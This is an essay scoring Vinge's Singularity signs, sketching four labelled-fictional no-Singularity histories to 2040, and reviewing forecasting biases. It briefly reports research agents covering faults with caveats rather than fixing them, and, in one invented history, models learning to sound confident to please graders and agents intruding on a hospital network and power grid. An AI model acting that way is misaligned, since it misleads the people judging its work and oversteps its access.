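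Vinge wrote that software projects would fail in "more and more spectacular ways", but it is hard to tell whether they have. In 2011 the British government began to dismantle a national programme for computerised health records that eventually cost about £10 billion. But the Standish Group, a consultancy that surveys software projects, reported that 31% were cancelled in 1994 and that 19% failed in 2015. The group doesn't publish its underlying data, and critics have disputed its definitions.

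Automation has failed in public. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after an automatic system repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 346 people. Boeing corrected the system, and airlines resumed flying the aircraft. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, but customers had most of them running again within days. People in Vinge's story abandon the technology, which didn't happen in either case.

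The sign about databases claims both that there would be a great deal of data and that nobody would have the software to exploit it. The data had arrived by 2012, when Vinge told Costello in an interview that the world had a "data glut" and that drawing conclusions from it was slipping beyond the abilities of unaided humans. But the data would have arrived in either future, so only the claim about software could help to distinguish them, and it turned out to be wrong. Vinge had suspected in 2007 that even in a slower world, biologists would fill their databases faster than anyone could analyse them. Google DeepMind trained its program AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory, and by 2022 it had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Language models are another example, since developers train them on much of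 the text on the internet.

The last sign, that strong AI does not arrive, is hard to judge, partly because Vinge never defined the term. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can now solve major mathematical problems but objected that the real goal is understanding. Many people in 2007 would have called AI that could do this strong AI. It still falls short of Vinge's Singularity because it does not surpass people at everything.

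This sign would be of little use even with a better definition. The absence of strong AI is nearly the same as the outcome Vinge was assuming, so an observer who waits for it gets no warning.

### The signs that a Singularity was coming

Vinge also listed signs that the Singularity was on its way. Here "present" counts in favour of a Singularity.

| Sign that a Singularity is coming | When Vinge listed it | What had happened by late 2026 | Verdict |
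|---|---|---|---|
| Automation replaces higher- and higher-level work | 1993 | It has in programming and parts of mathematics | Present |
| True technological unemployment | 1993 | Little trace in economy-wide figures | Absent so far |
| Radical ideas become commonplace ever faster | 1993 | Nobody has an agreed measure | Unclear |
| Computer hardware keeps improving | 2008 | It has, mainly through parallel machines | Present |
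| Fewer tasks remain that only people can do | 2008 | Many have gone, including most routine programming | Present |

The last row comes from Robin Hanson's image of a shoreline between the tasks that machines can do and those that only people can. Vinge wrote that human-only tasks had once formed a continent, which by the end of the 1990s had shrunk to an archipelago, and asked whether any of the islands was safe. But machines can take over a particular task in either future. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people could infer very little from that about when machines would take over the rest.

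Vinge's sign of unemployment can now be compared with economic data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve American economic series that should move if AI is causing explosive growth. The lab's researchers fit each series to data up to 2019, simulate how it might have moved if it had stayed around its 2010 level, and compare the simulations with what happened. A result at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence of a takeoff, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. In June 2026, two series gave strong evidence, three gave mild evidence and seven were neutral. The neutral series included output and output per hour worked, which would rise if machines were replacing workers on a large scale.

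If nothing had changed since 2010 and the series were unrelated, about 2.4 of the twelve would reach the 80th percentile by chance, and the chance of five or more doing so would be roughly 7%. Several of the series overlap, so the true chance is probably higher. The two strong results are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were already rising before the AI boom, but the lab deliberately counts the persistence of an old trend as evidence. It concludes that there is no decisive evidence of takeoff, which seems right.

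Some of the sceptics in Zorpette and Horgan's report proposed more specific tests than Vinge did. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi suggested showing a machine a picture and asking for a concise description of what was happening. No program in 2008 came close, but ordinary chatbots now do it in seconds, so the test was an excellent sign of progress in AI. However, Koch and Tononi meant it as a test of consciousness, and few people think a chatbot's captions settle whether it is conscious. The roboticist Rodney Brooks named four abilities that any general AI would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought they might take ten years or a hundred. AI clearly now has the language ability, while dexterity is the most doubtful of the four. Because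 Brooks listed the abilities separately, readers can see where progress has been uneven, which they couldn't do with a single sign called "strong AI".

Vinge's own range still has four years to run, so it is too early to say his forecast failed. In 2008 he also made it harder to prove wrong. He stood by 2030 "assuming we avoid showstopping catastrophes", a condition he had not attached to the range in 1993. A nuclear war that stopped AI research in 2028, for example, would disprove the 1993 forecast but not the 2008 one.

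Informed people still disagree widely about those four years. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. A month earlier, the economist John Quiggin (2026) wrote in *The Singularity has been postponed* that superhuman AI is twenty years away, "like fusion power".

Economic signs might not show in time whether the Singularity is coming. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a passage from the 2008 essay in which a research group is exploring variations on a theory, one experiment finally works, and the result transforms the world within hours. If it happens that way, a tracker that Stanford updates monthly would show nothing beforehand, though it might detect a transition that took years.

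### What a better list would have included

The most useful of Vinge's signs was the one he picked out in 1998, how people make the most powerful software, because outsiders can observe it early. In 2012 a neural network won an important image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the best conventional entry. If Vinge had predicted in 2005 that by 2015 a trained network would beat hand-engineered programs by a wide margin in an open competition, he would have had a clear result three years before the deadline and a decade before most of the public had heard of language models. Demand for hardware was also a good sign, but a slower one, because buyers react only after they have seen what the software can do.

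The chip sign might have misled a careful observer. Vinge gave it a date and a cause, which is more than he did for the others, but "performance" could mean the speed of one processor or the power of a whole machine, and by 2005 the two were growing at different rates. An observer who also checked the cause would have noticed that engineers were still able to design new chips, and should then have given the sign much less weight, since a stall caused by heat is weak evidence about whether people can automate design.

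Other signs were too vague to score in any year. When an interviewer for Wired's *Singular Visionary* asked Vinge whether he saw evidence of a coming singularity, he answered with the theory that we have not met any aliens because advanced civilisations become too strange to contact. He found the theory more convincing because he could see us "becoming weird before my very eyes", which every generation can say of its own time.

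A more serious weakness is that nearly all the signs assume the same cause, a failure of software. In 2005 Vinge allowed that hardware engineers might run out of inventiveness, but most of the symptoms he then listed were still about software. The absence of those symptoms is good evidence that software has not failed in the way he imagined. How much it should lower the probability of a future without a Singularity depends on how many other ways such a future could come about.

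Suppose that in 2007 someone gave a 50% chance to there being no Singularity by 2050, and attributed four-fifths of that chance to software failure. Suppose also that the record since then is a tenth as likely if software is failing as it is under either a Singularity or the other causes of a halt. The 40 points for software failure then shrink to 4, while the 10 points for other causes and the 50 for a Singularity stay the same. The new probability of no Singularity is 14 out of 64, or about 22%. If software failure had made up only two-fifths of the original chance, the same evidence would leave 32 out of 82, or about 39%. These numbers are invented, but the two results differ only because of the weight given to the other causes, for which Vinge listed hardly any signs.

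Working software would not prevent a shortage of electricity, a collapse in investment or a government ban. Vinge considered a ban in 1993 and dismissed it. Even if every government were in "deadly fear" of the Singularity, he wrote, progress would continue, because any country that forbade the research would only ensure that someone else got there first. He may have been right, but he gave his readers no signs to watch for in case he was wrong.

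## A no-Singularity history written from the facts of 2026

The assumed outcome is that by the end of 2040 no AI surpasses humans in every intellectual and creative respect, and no global catastrophe has intervened. Vinge's range ends ten years before 2040, the year in which he pictured old nerds asking where the Singularity had got to.

The word "every" makes this outcome too easy to reach. If AI in 2040 did everything better than people except write comic novels, the literal definition would not count that as a Singularity, and hardly anyone would agree. So in each history below, the best people are still better than AI at several kinds of work, including choosing and carrying out research, because an AI that surpassed people at research could probably close the other gaps itself. Specialists could judge this by comparing work without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced it. "AI"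 includes any number of systems working together. A global catastrophe means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so a recession or a regional war does not count.

### Who would be surprised

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind, would probably be surprised by a future without a Singularity. In November 2026 Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to the news site Digg. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Hassabis expects AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. Both forecasts could come true without a Singularity, which would require AI to surpass people and not just match them. But AI would then have to match people by about 2029 and fail to surpass them in the following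 eleven years, which would need a good explanation.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect something closer to the assumed outcome. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society, reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

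Narayanan and Kapoor's view still differs from the assumed outcome, because they expect AI to become far more advanced and say they do not know what comes after that. Much of their argument is about how slowly organisations adopt inventions, but slow adoption would not stop a machine in a laboratory from surpassing everybody.

In the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) has since called the framework correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and announced a research organisation that will test for recursive self-improvement. Narayanan was honest to state the condition, but it excludes from the forecast the case that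 worried Vinge.

In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debate to Vinge's 1993 essay and his novels. They call it "a scandal" that this dream of the 1990s is still alive.

The four histories that follow are illustrations, not forecasts. Everything in them after December 2026 is invented, and none of them carries a probability.

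### The money stops

> *January 2041.* The companies that built data centres in 2026 expected revenue to arrive before their debts came due. Customers liked AI but took years to reorganise their work around it, and competition kept prices low. In 2028 a data-centre operator failed to refinance its bonds. Its largest customer was also one of its lenders, and a chip maker that had invested in both companies cut its sales forecast the same week. By 2029 no AI company could borrow on terms it would accept. The survivors kept selling their existing models at a profit and dismissed most of their researchers without losing customers. Governments might have paid for the research, but they had just rescued two banks and had little money left. Pension funds that had lost money stayed away for a decade. By the time investors came back in 2038, the people who knew how to train the largest models had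 retired or changed careers.

The operator's failure is only a trigger. The story depends on lenders, customers and suppliers being so closely linked that one failure affects them all, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gives some support for this. It calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and finds that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. It also reports war in the Middle East, higher bond yields and growing doubts about government debt, any of which could be the trigger instead.

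The Bank of England estimates that bond issues by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest clouds, will more than double to over $305 billion in 2026, about 8% of all issues by investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the Bank puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly over $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities.

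Heavy borrowing is necessary for this history but is a poor sign that the history is unfolding, because companies would also borrow heavily in a future where the loans pay off. A fall in borrowing is ambiguous too, since a company that earns enough doesn't need to borrow. A fall in both borrowing and capital spending would be informative, but in late 2026 both are rising fast.

A second sign is how much a leading laboratory spends on computing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A fall from one year to the next would be startling.

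The crash is easier to believe than the decade after it. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, which a medium-sized company or one willing billionaire could pay. A shortage of money would not stop the final training run, so it would have to stop the experiments that lead up to a new model. The companies in the story therefore dismiss their researchers, and the story would fail if a few of those researchers found an employer willing to wait for results.

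### Governments forbid it

In 1993, Vinge ruled out a ban as a way to prevent the Singularity because he expected competition between countries to defeat any ban. A history in which a ban works therefore needs a reason for rival countries to stop competing.

> *January 2041.* Nobody died in the incidents that changed the law. In 2027 AI agents that a company was testing got into a hospital group's network. In 2028 trading by other agents brought a stock exchange to a halt. In 2029 American and Chinese engineers each found agents in their own power grid, and neither government could find out whose they were. By then Congress had given a regulator the power to stop training runs. China's leaders also worried that a system its makers could not control would not be loyal to the Party. In 2031 the two governments agreed to cap what new models could do, forbade AI to run AI research unsupervised,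 and put inspectors in each other's laboratories. Both cheated, but they caught each other often enough to keep the cheating small. In 2036 a new American president promised to withdraw from the agreement, then changed her mind after the first briefing. The two sides have raised the cap twice. The best AI systems allowed by law are now about as capable as those of 2032.

Federal law is the first thing to watch. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the story. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but it is a discussion draft with one Republican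 backer. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. Most bills in Congress fail, so these proposals are weak evidence for the story. A committee vote would be stronger evidence.

An American law would not be enough without China, and the sources on this point favour Vinge. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). Leaders do reverse themselves on arms control, but usually after less definite statements.

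AI companies have moved further than governments have. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. Kaplan's disclosure was part of Anthropic's reply. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks in late November, citing concerns about self-improvement. Six weeks is very little compared with the decade the history needs, but a pure race would not produce even that delay.

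Enforcement may be the larger obstacle. Laws and proposed treaties often identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, because large clusters of chips are hard to hide. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Anthropic's statement that most of the year's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It also reports a warning from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that a threshold of 10²⁶ would on its own miss some very capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN concluded that unmonitored computers may soon be enough to train dangerous systems, if they are not already. Another user replied that the disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models, not all, so the strongest may have used more. Either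 way, the treaty of 2031 could not rely on counting chips, and governments have much less experience inspecting research ideas.

### Progress flattens while chips and power run short

> *January 2041.* People still ask why AI did not keep improving at the pace of 2026. Much of that year's improvement came from things a laboratory can do only once, such as cleaning up its data and having AI agents try every idea in the literature that took little compute to test. By 2029 those ideas had run out. The rest could be tested only on very large models, so each test took months on a large cluster. The laboratories had a million AI researchers waiting for computing time. They could not add capacity fast enough to shorten the wait, because voters across America had turned against data centres, the places that wanted them waited years for electrical equipment, and a single Dutch company made the machines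 that print the most advanced chips. By 2033 a new model came out every three years, and many customers skipped one. Nothing collapsed, and AI improved between 2030 and 2040 roughly as cars did between 1980 and 2000.

This history needs both of its causes. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to the recent growth in capabilities. If so, a shortage of chips alone would only slow AI down, while a drought of ideas would hurt badly. (He also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find the better algorithms.)

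Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two combine, which comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If a laboratory gets ten times the labour but no more chips, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. Ten times as much of both speeds it up tenfold. Under this formula, the million queuing researchers would still be useful, because more labour always helps, however scarce chips are. For the history to be plausible, the formula must break down at the extremes and some ideas must be impossible to test without a large experiment, but nobody knows whether this is the case.

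Some evidence supports the part about one-off gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, in different combinations. Better data made training about 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. A laboratory can filter the internet well only once. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ in Kaplan's disclosure, and they tested the models on fairly easy questions.

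Pretraining loss might seem to be the best single measure of a slowdown. It measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it to be useful, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, compared 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same set of the company's own code. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This is close to the opposite of the slowdown in the history, though the faster rate is based on less than a year of data and one company's code.

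Loss can also be a misleading measure of progress. Faisal reports Kaplan's figures for three older OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability because developers had greatly improved the later stages of training. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. An observer who watched only loss would have reported a stall during rapid progress, so the index must also flatten before the sign counts.

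Electricity is the other indicator to watch, and here the evidence does favour the no-Singularity history. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because measures reach the ballot mainly where opponents are already organised, and a company that loses in one county can try the next one or another country.

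### AI stays strong only where someone can check the answer

> *January 2041.* By 2030 AI wrote nearly all software and proved theorems whose proofs took mathematicians a year to read. Its developers had trained it by setting problems, checking the answers and rewarding the right ones, millions of times a day. A computer can check a proof in seconds, but it takes ten years to find out whether a research question was worth asking, and the people best placed to judge disagree. The laboratories hired thousands of specialists to grade essays, designs and research plans, but the models learned to sound confident and use headings because graders liked both. In 2032 the largest laboratory gave up on this training because it already had more profitable work with checkable answers than it could handle. Science became much faster, and then its pace levelled off. People now choose the research questions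 and AI answers them within days. Scientists run forty projects at once, and it is still easy to tell good scientists from bad ones.

Kapoor and his colleagues believe that this gap already exists and is growing. The best evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the results as if for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers clearly failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

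How the agents failed matters for this history. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and used less than half of their main budget. They had AI reviewers criticise the drafts dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So the agents could get a fair judgement of their work and still not improve it much.

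Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Repeating one of the questions with a different model produced nearly all the same failures. But both models are older than the best models of December 2026, and this field changes a lot in a few months.

Other tests suggest that AI may be weak at tasks that are long or new, rather than tasks that are hard to grade. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of its gains. They could measure their own success, so a lack of checkable answers cannot explain the result. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But they fail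 75% of complex coding tasks concerned with running models, even though code is among the easiest things to check. If the weakness is with long or new tasks, ordinary progress might remove it well before 2040.

The second sign is that AI has increased coding much more than it has increased finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan (September 2026). This gap fits the history, because deciding what to build is hard to check. But the gap could also exist because companies take years to change how they test and release software. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that delay in any future, including one where a Singularity is five years away.

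### Thresholds and deadlines

The thresholds below are judgements made in December 2026. Someone who disagrees should change them now and not in 2029.

| History | Sign | Threshold and deadline | Reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Hyperscalers' bond issues and capital spending | Both fall by a third in one calendar year, by the end of 2029 | Both rising |
| Money | Anthropic's spending on computing | Lower than a year earlier for two quarters running, by the end of 2028 | Growing about fourfold a year |
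| Governments | US federal law | A regulator can stop a training run, by the end of 2029 | Three major proposals, none of them law |
| Governments | Agreement between the US and China | A signed cap on capabilities with inspections, by the end of 2031 | None, and the US president speaks of a race |
| Flattening | OpenAI's pretraining loss and the best score on the capability index | Over the same 12 months, loss falls by less than 0.022 and the score rises by less than 5 points, by the end of 2030 | Loss falling at a rate of 0.156 a year |
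| Flattening | Local votes on data centres | Opponents win most measures in at least 25 states, in November 2028 | They won nearly all of 41 measures in 10 states |
| Checking | Research papers by AI, graded by the original researchers | Graders reject all of at least ten papers by the best agents of 2029 | Graders rejected both of two |
| Checking | Software releases compared with coding activity | In a repeat on 2029 data, the rise in releases is still under a third of the rise in coding | At the top of the range, one-sixth |

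The votes and the signs in the last two rows already point towards a future without a Singularity, but they are also the signs that other explanations fit best. The fifth row should use one fixed version of the capability index, because Kaplan's scores come from Anthropic's own variant of an index that Epoch AI publishes.

### A sign against most of the histories

In all four histories, people still direct AI research in the 2030s. Clear evidence that AI was taking over that research would therefore make all four less likely, and by late 2026 there is a good deal of evidence that AI is at least speeding it up.

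METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the acceleration of AI progress at Anthropic in a report the company commissioned. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts that METR estimated the past year's improvement in benchmark scores would previously have taken two years, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues from the public version of the report that the company has already crossed this threshold. Cotra adds that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounded, but calls that extrapolation naive.

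Salvaggio points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR considered most useful and was about to sell shares to the public. Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disputes its cause. A company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computing power, and after allowing for that, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also does not separate engineering, which the agents in the rejected papers did well, from choosing what to study, which they did badly.

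The acceleration counts most heavily against the third history, which requires it to end within about three years. It counts less against the fourth, because AI could make engineering ten times faster and still leave people to choose the questions. It may even raise the probability of the second history, because governments are more likely to forbid something that frightens them, and a visible approach to the Singularity would frighten them. Recording the METR estimate simply as "evidence for a Singularity" would miss this last effect.

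### Official scenarios of a stall

Governments have also written futures in which AI stalls, set at much nearer dates. In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, including one called "AI Disappoints". In it, the best systems have only just moved beyond the generative AI of 2023, many businesses struggle to use them well, and disappointed investors look for the next big thing. In early 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the stalled scenario, AI can still do many tasks that take people hours, but it makes persistent errors and needs human guidance.

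Two signs from the British scenario, trouble among business users and loss of interest among investors, would fit the history in which the money stops. The first is partly present. As for the second, the Bank of England reports repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn, but investors who are buying $305 billion of bonds are unlikely to be losing interest.

Both stall scenarios describe how capable AI will be in 2030, so they dated quickly. Agents that can do six days of research engineering without help have already passed the British scenario's frontier, and laboratories will still know how to build them in 2030. A stall defined by a rate of progress, such as a gain of less than five points on an index in a year, could still begin at any time. The official scenarios also stop in 2030. If progress halted tomorrow and resumed in 2031, the OECD's first scenario might look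 roughly right, but the assumed outcome for 2040 could still be wrong.

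## Why imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier, and how to correct for it

Anyone who reads four histories of a future without a Singularity will probably come away thinking that future likelier, even though every event in them after December 2026 is invented. Heuer warned analysts about this effect, and psychologists have measured it many times since the 1970s. It is the most serious objection to the exercise as a forecasting method, because the writer spends hours imagining an outcome they had reasons to think unlikely.

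### Imagining the outcome is enough

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment in which 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Students who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did, although neither group had learned anything new about the candidates. Some students also explained the victory they had imagined, but this made no further difference. Carter won, so it was only by luck that the students who imagined his victory made better forecasts.

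In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the defending college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ reliably. Invitations depend largely on records, so these results are hard to reconcile. A forecaster can look for the same mismatch in their own predictions. If writing the history raises their probability of no Singularity by 2040 but leaves all their forecasts for 2028 unchanged, the story has probably influenced them more than any reasoning about causes.

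The effect also appears when people know that the event is hypothetical. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which people read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients, then explained why a patient might later have committed suicide, for example, or contributed to the Peace Corps. Afterwards, they thought the event more likely. In a related experiment, people who had explained a theory about social behaviour remained more confident in it a week later. Setting the history aside for a few days is therefore unlikely to be enough to remove the effect.

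The usual explanation is that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily they can bring it to mind, and imagining it makes that easier. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of experiments on this effect, the psychologist Derek Koehler argued instead that people who explain or imagine something temporarily assume it is true, then ask how well it accounts for the evidence. While it lasts, the assumption changes how they see the problem, what information they look for and how they interpret it. For example, the November 2026 votes against data centres may look like the start of a long shortage to someone who has assumed that no Singularity comes, but like a sign of how fast the industry is growing to someone who has assumed that one does.

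If Koehler is right, any task that has people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. This is a problem for the exercise, because treating the outcome as certain seems to help people find more reasons but also distorts their judgement. Dropping the instruction to assume the outcome would lose the benefit, so writers have to correct their judgement afterwards.

People overestimate some outcomes even when nobody asks them to imagine or explain anything. In *Inflation of Conditional Predictions* (2006), Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork showed 30 students pairs of Hebrew words and asked what percentage of people would give the second word as their immediate response to the first. The students' estimates averaged 49.6%, but the true average was 9.4%. For pairs in which only about 4% of people give that response, the average estimate was around 62%. Once the students had seen the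 second word, it seemed an obvious response to the first. A retrospective has a similar effect, since its readers know how the story starts and ends. But few people have any practice at estimating word associations, so the error in a political forecast may be much smaller.

### A story that seems likelier than one of its parts

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations.

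| Outcome in 1983 | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Suspension of relations | 0.14% |
| Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations | 0.47% |

The averages are geometric means. An invasion together with a suspension cannot be more probable than a suspension, because every case of both is also a case of suspension. Judging the combination more probable is called the conjunction fallacy. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one of the statements, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion".

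The same design means that no forecaster contradicted themselves, and the experiment doesn't show which group was further from the truth. Suppose the chance of an invasion was 1%, an invasion would have led to a suspension 40% of the time, and the chance of a suspension for any other reason was 0.1%. Then the probability of both events is 0.4%, and the total probability of a suspension is about 0.5%. With these invented figures, the group that read about Poland was nearly right and the other group's estimate was much too low because its members had not thought of an invasion, which would be an argument for writing histories of unlikely events.

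Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely both are together. A forecaster who thinks "if they invade Poland, relations could well collapse" starts from about 40% and does not reduce it enough to account for the small chance of an invasion.

A simpler experiment supports the idea that the causal link matters. Students were asked about a man chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% of the 115 wrongly thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's heart attack and a different man's age, the share making the error fell to 29%. Tversky and Kahneman concluded from other problems that mentioning a cause raises the judged probability most when the cause is plausible, fairly likely in itself, and not something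 people would have thought of unprompted, and good retrospectives contain many such causes.

The history in which AI companies run out of money shows how much a chain of plausible steps can mislead. It has roughly eight steps:

1. Revenue arrives later than the debts come due.
2. A data-centre operator fails to refinance its bonds.
3. The failure spreads to its lenders and suppliers.
4. AI companies can no longer borrow on acceptable terms.
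5. They dismiss most of their researchers.
6. Governments do not pay for the research.
7. Investors stay away for a decade.
8. By then, too few people know how to train the largest models.

Suppose that each step has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole history is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17.

So a history can have eight steps that each seem quite likely, at 80%, and still have only a 17% chance of coming true. For the whole history to be more likely than not, each step would need a probability of about 92%. Even 80% is too high for several of these steps, especially the decade without investment. At 70% each, the chance of the whole history falls to 6%.

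The 17% is the probability of this particular history, and the outcome could also come about in other ways. For example, governments might pay for some research and get poor results. Multiplying the probabilities of a long list of steps can make an outcome look less likely than it is if the writer ignores other routes or forgets that success at one step often makes the next easier.

Scenarios can also mislead because, as Tversky and Kahneman pointed out, a plan succeeds through one sequence of likely steps, which makes a good story, but can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. A plan with eight independent steps, each 80% likely to succeed, will fail 83% of the time. Writing one detailed account of how a Singularity arrives, or of a stall, could therefore make people too confident in that outcome.

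### Why describing the parts raises the total

Koehler and Tversky went on to develop a general theory of these judgements in *Support Theory* (1994). The theory is that people assign probabilities to *descriptions* of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If *s* stands for support, the judged probability of A rather than B is

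P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Splitting a description into parts usually increases its total support. The parts remind people of possibilities they had forgotten and draw attention to ones they had neglected. If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose a forecaster gives "no Singularity by 2040" a support of 3 and "a Singularity by 2040" a support of 7. The forecaster's probability of no Singularity is 3 / (3 + 7), or 30%. Now the forecaster separately considers a financial crash, a ban, a slowdown and a failure to train AI on work that nobody can check, and gives them supports of 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1. The support for no Singularity is now 6, so its probability rises to 6 / (6 + 7), or 46%, although the forecaster has learned no new facts. If describing several routes *to* a Singularity then doubled its support to 14,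 the probability of no Singularity would return to 6 / (6 + 14), or 30%.

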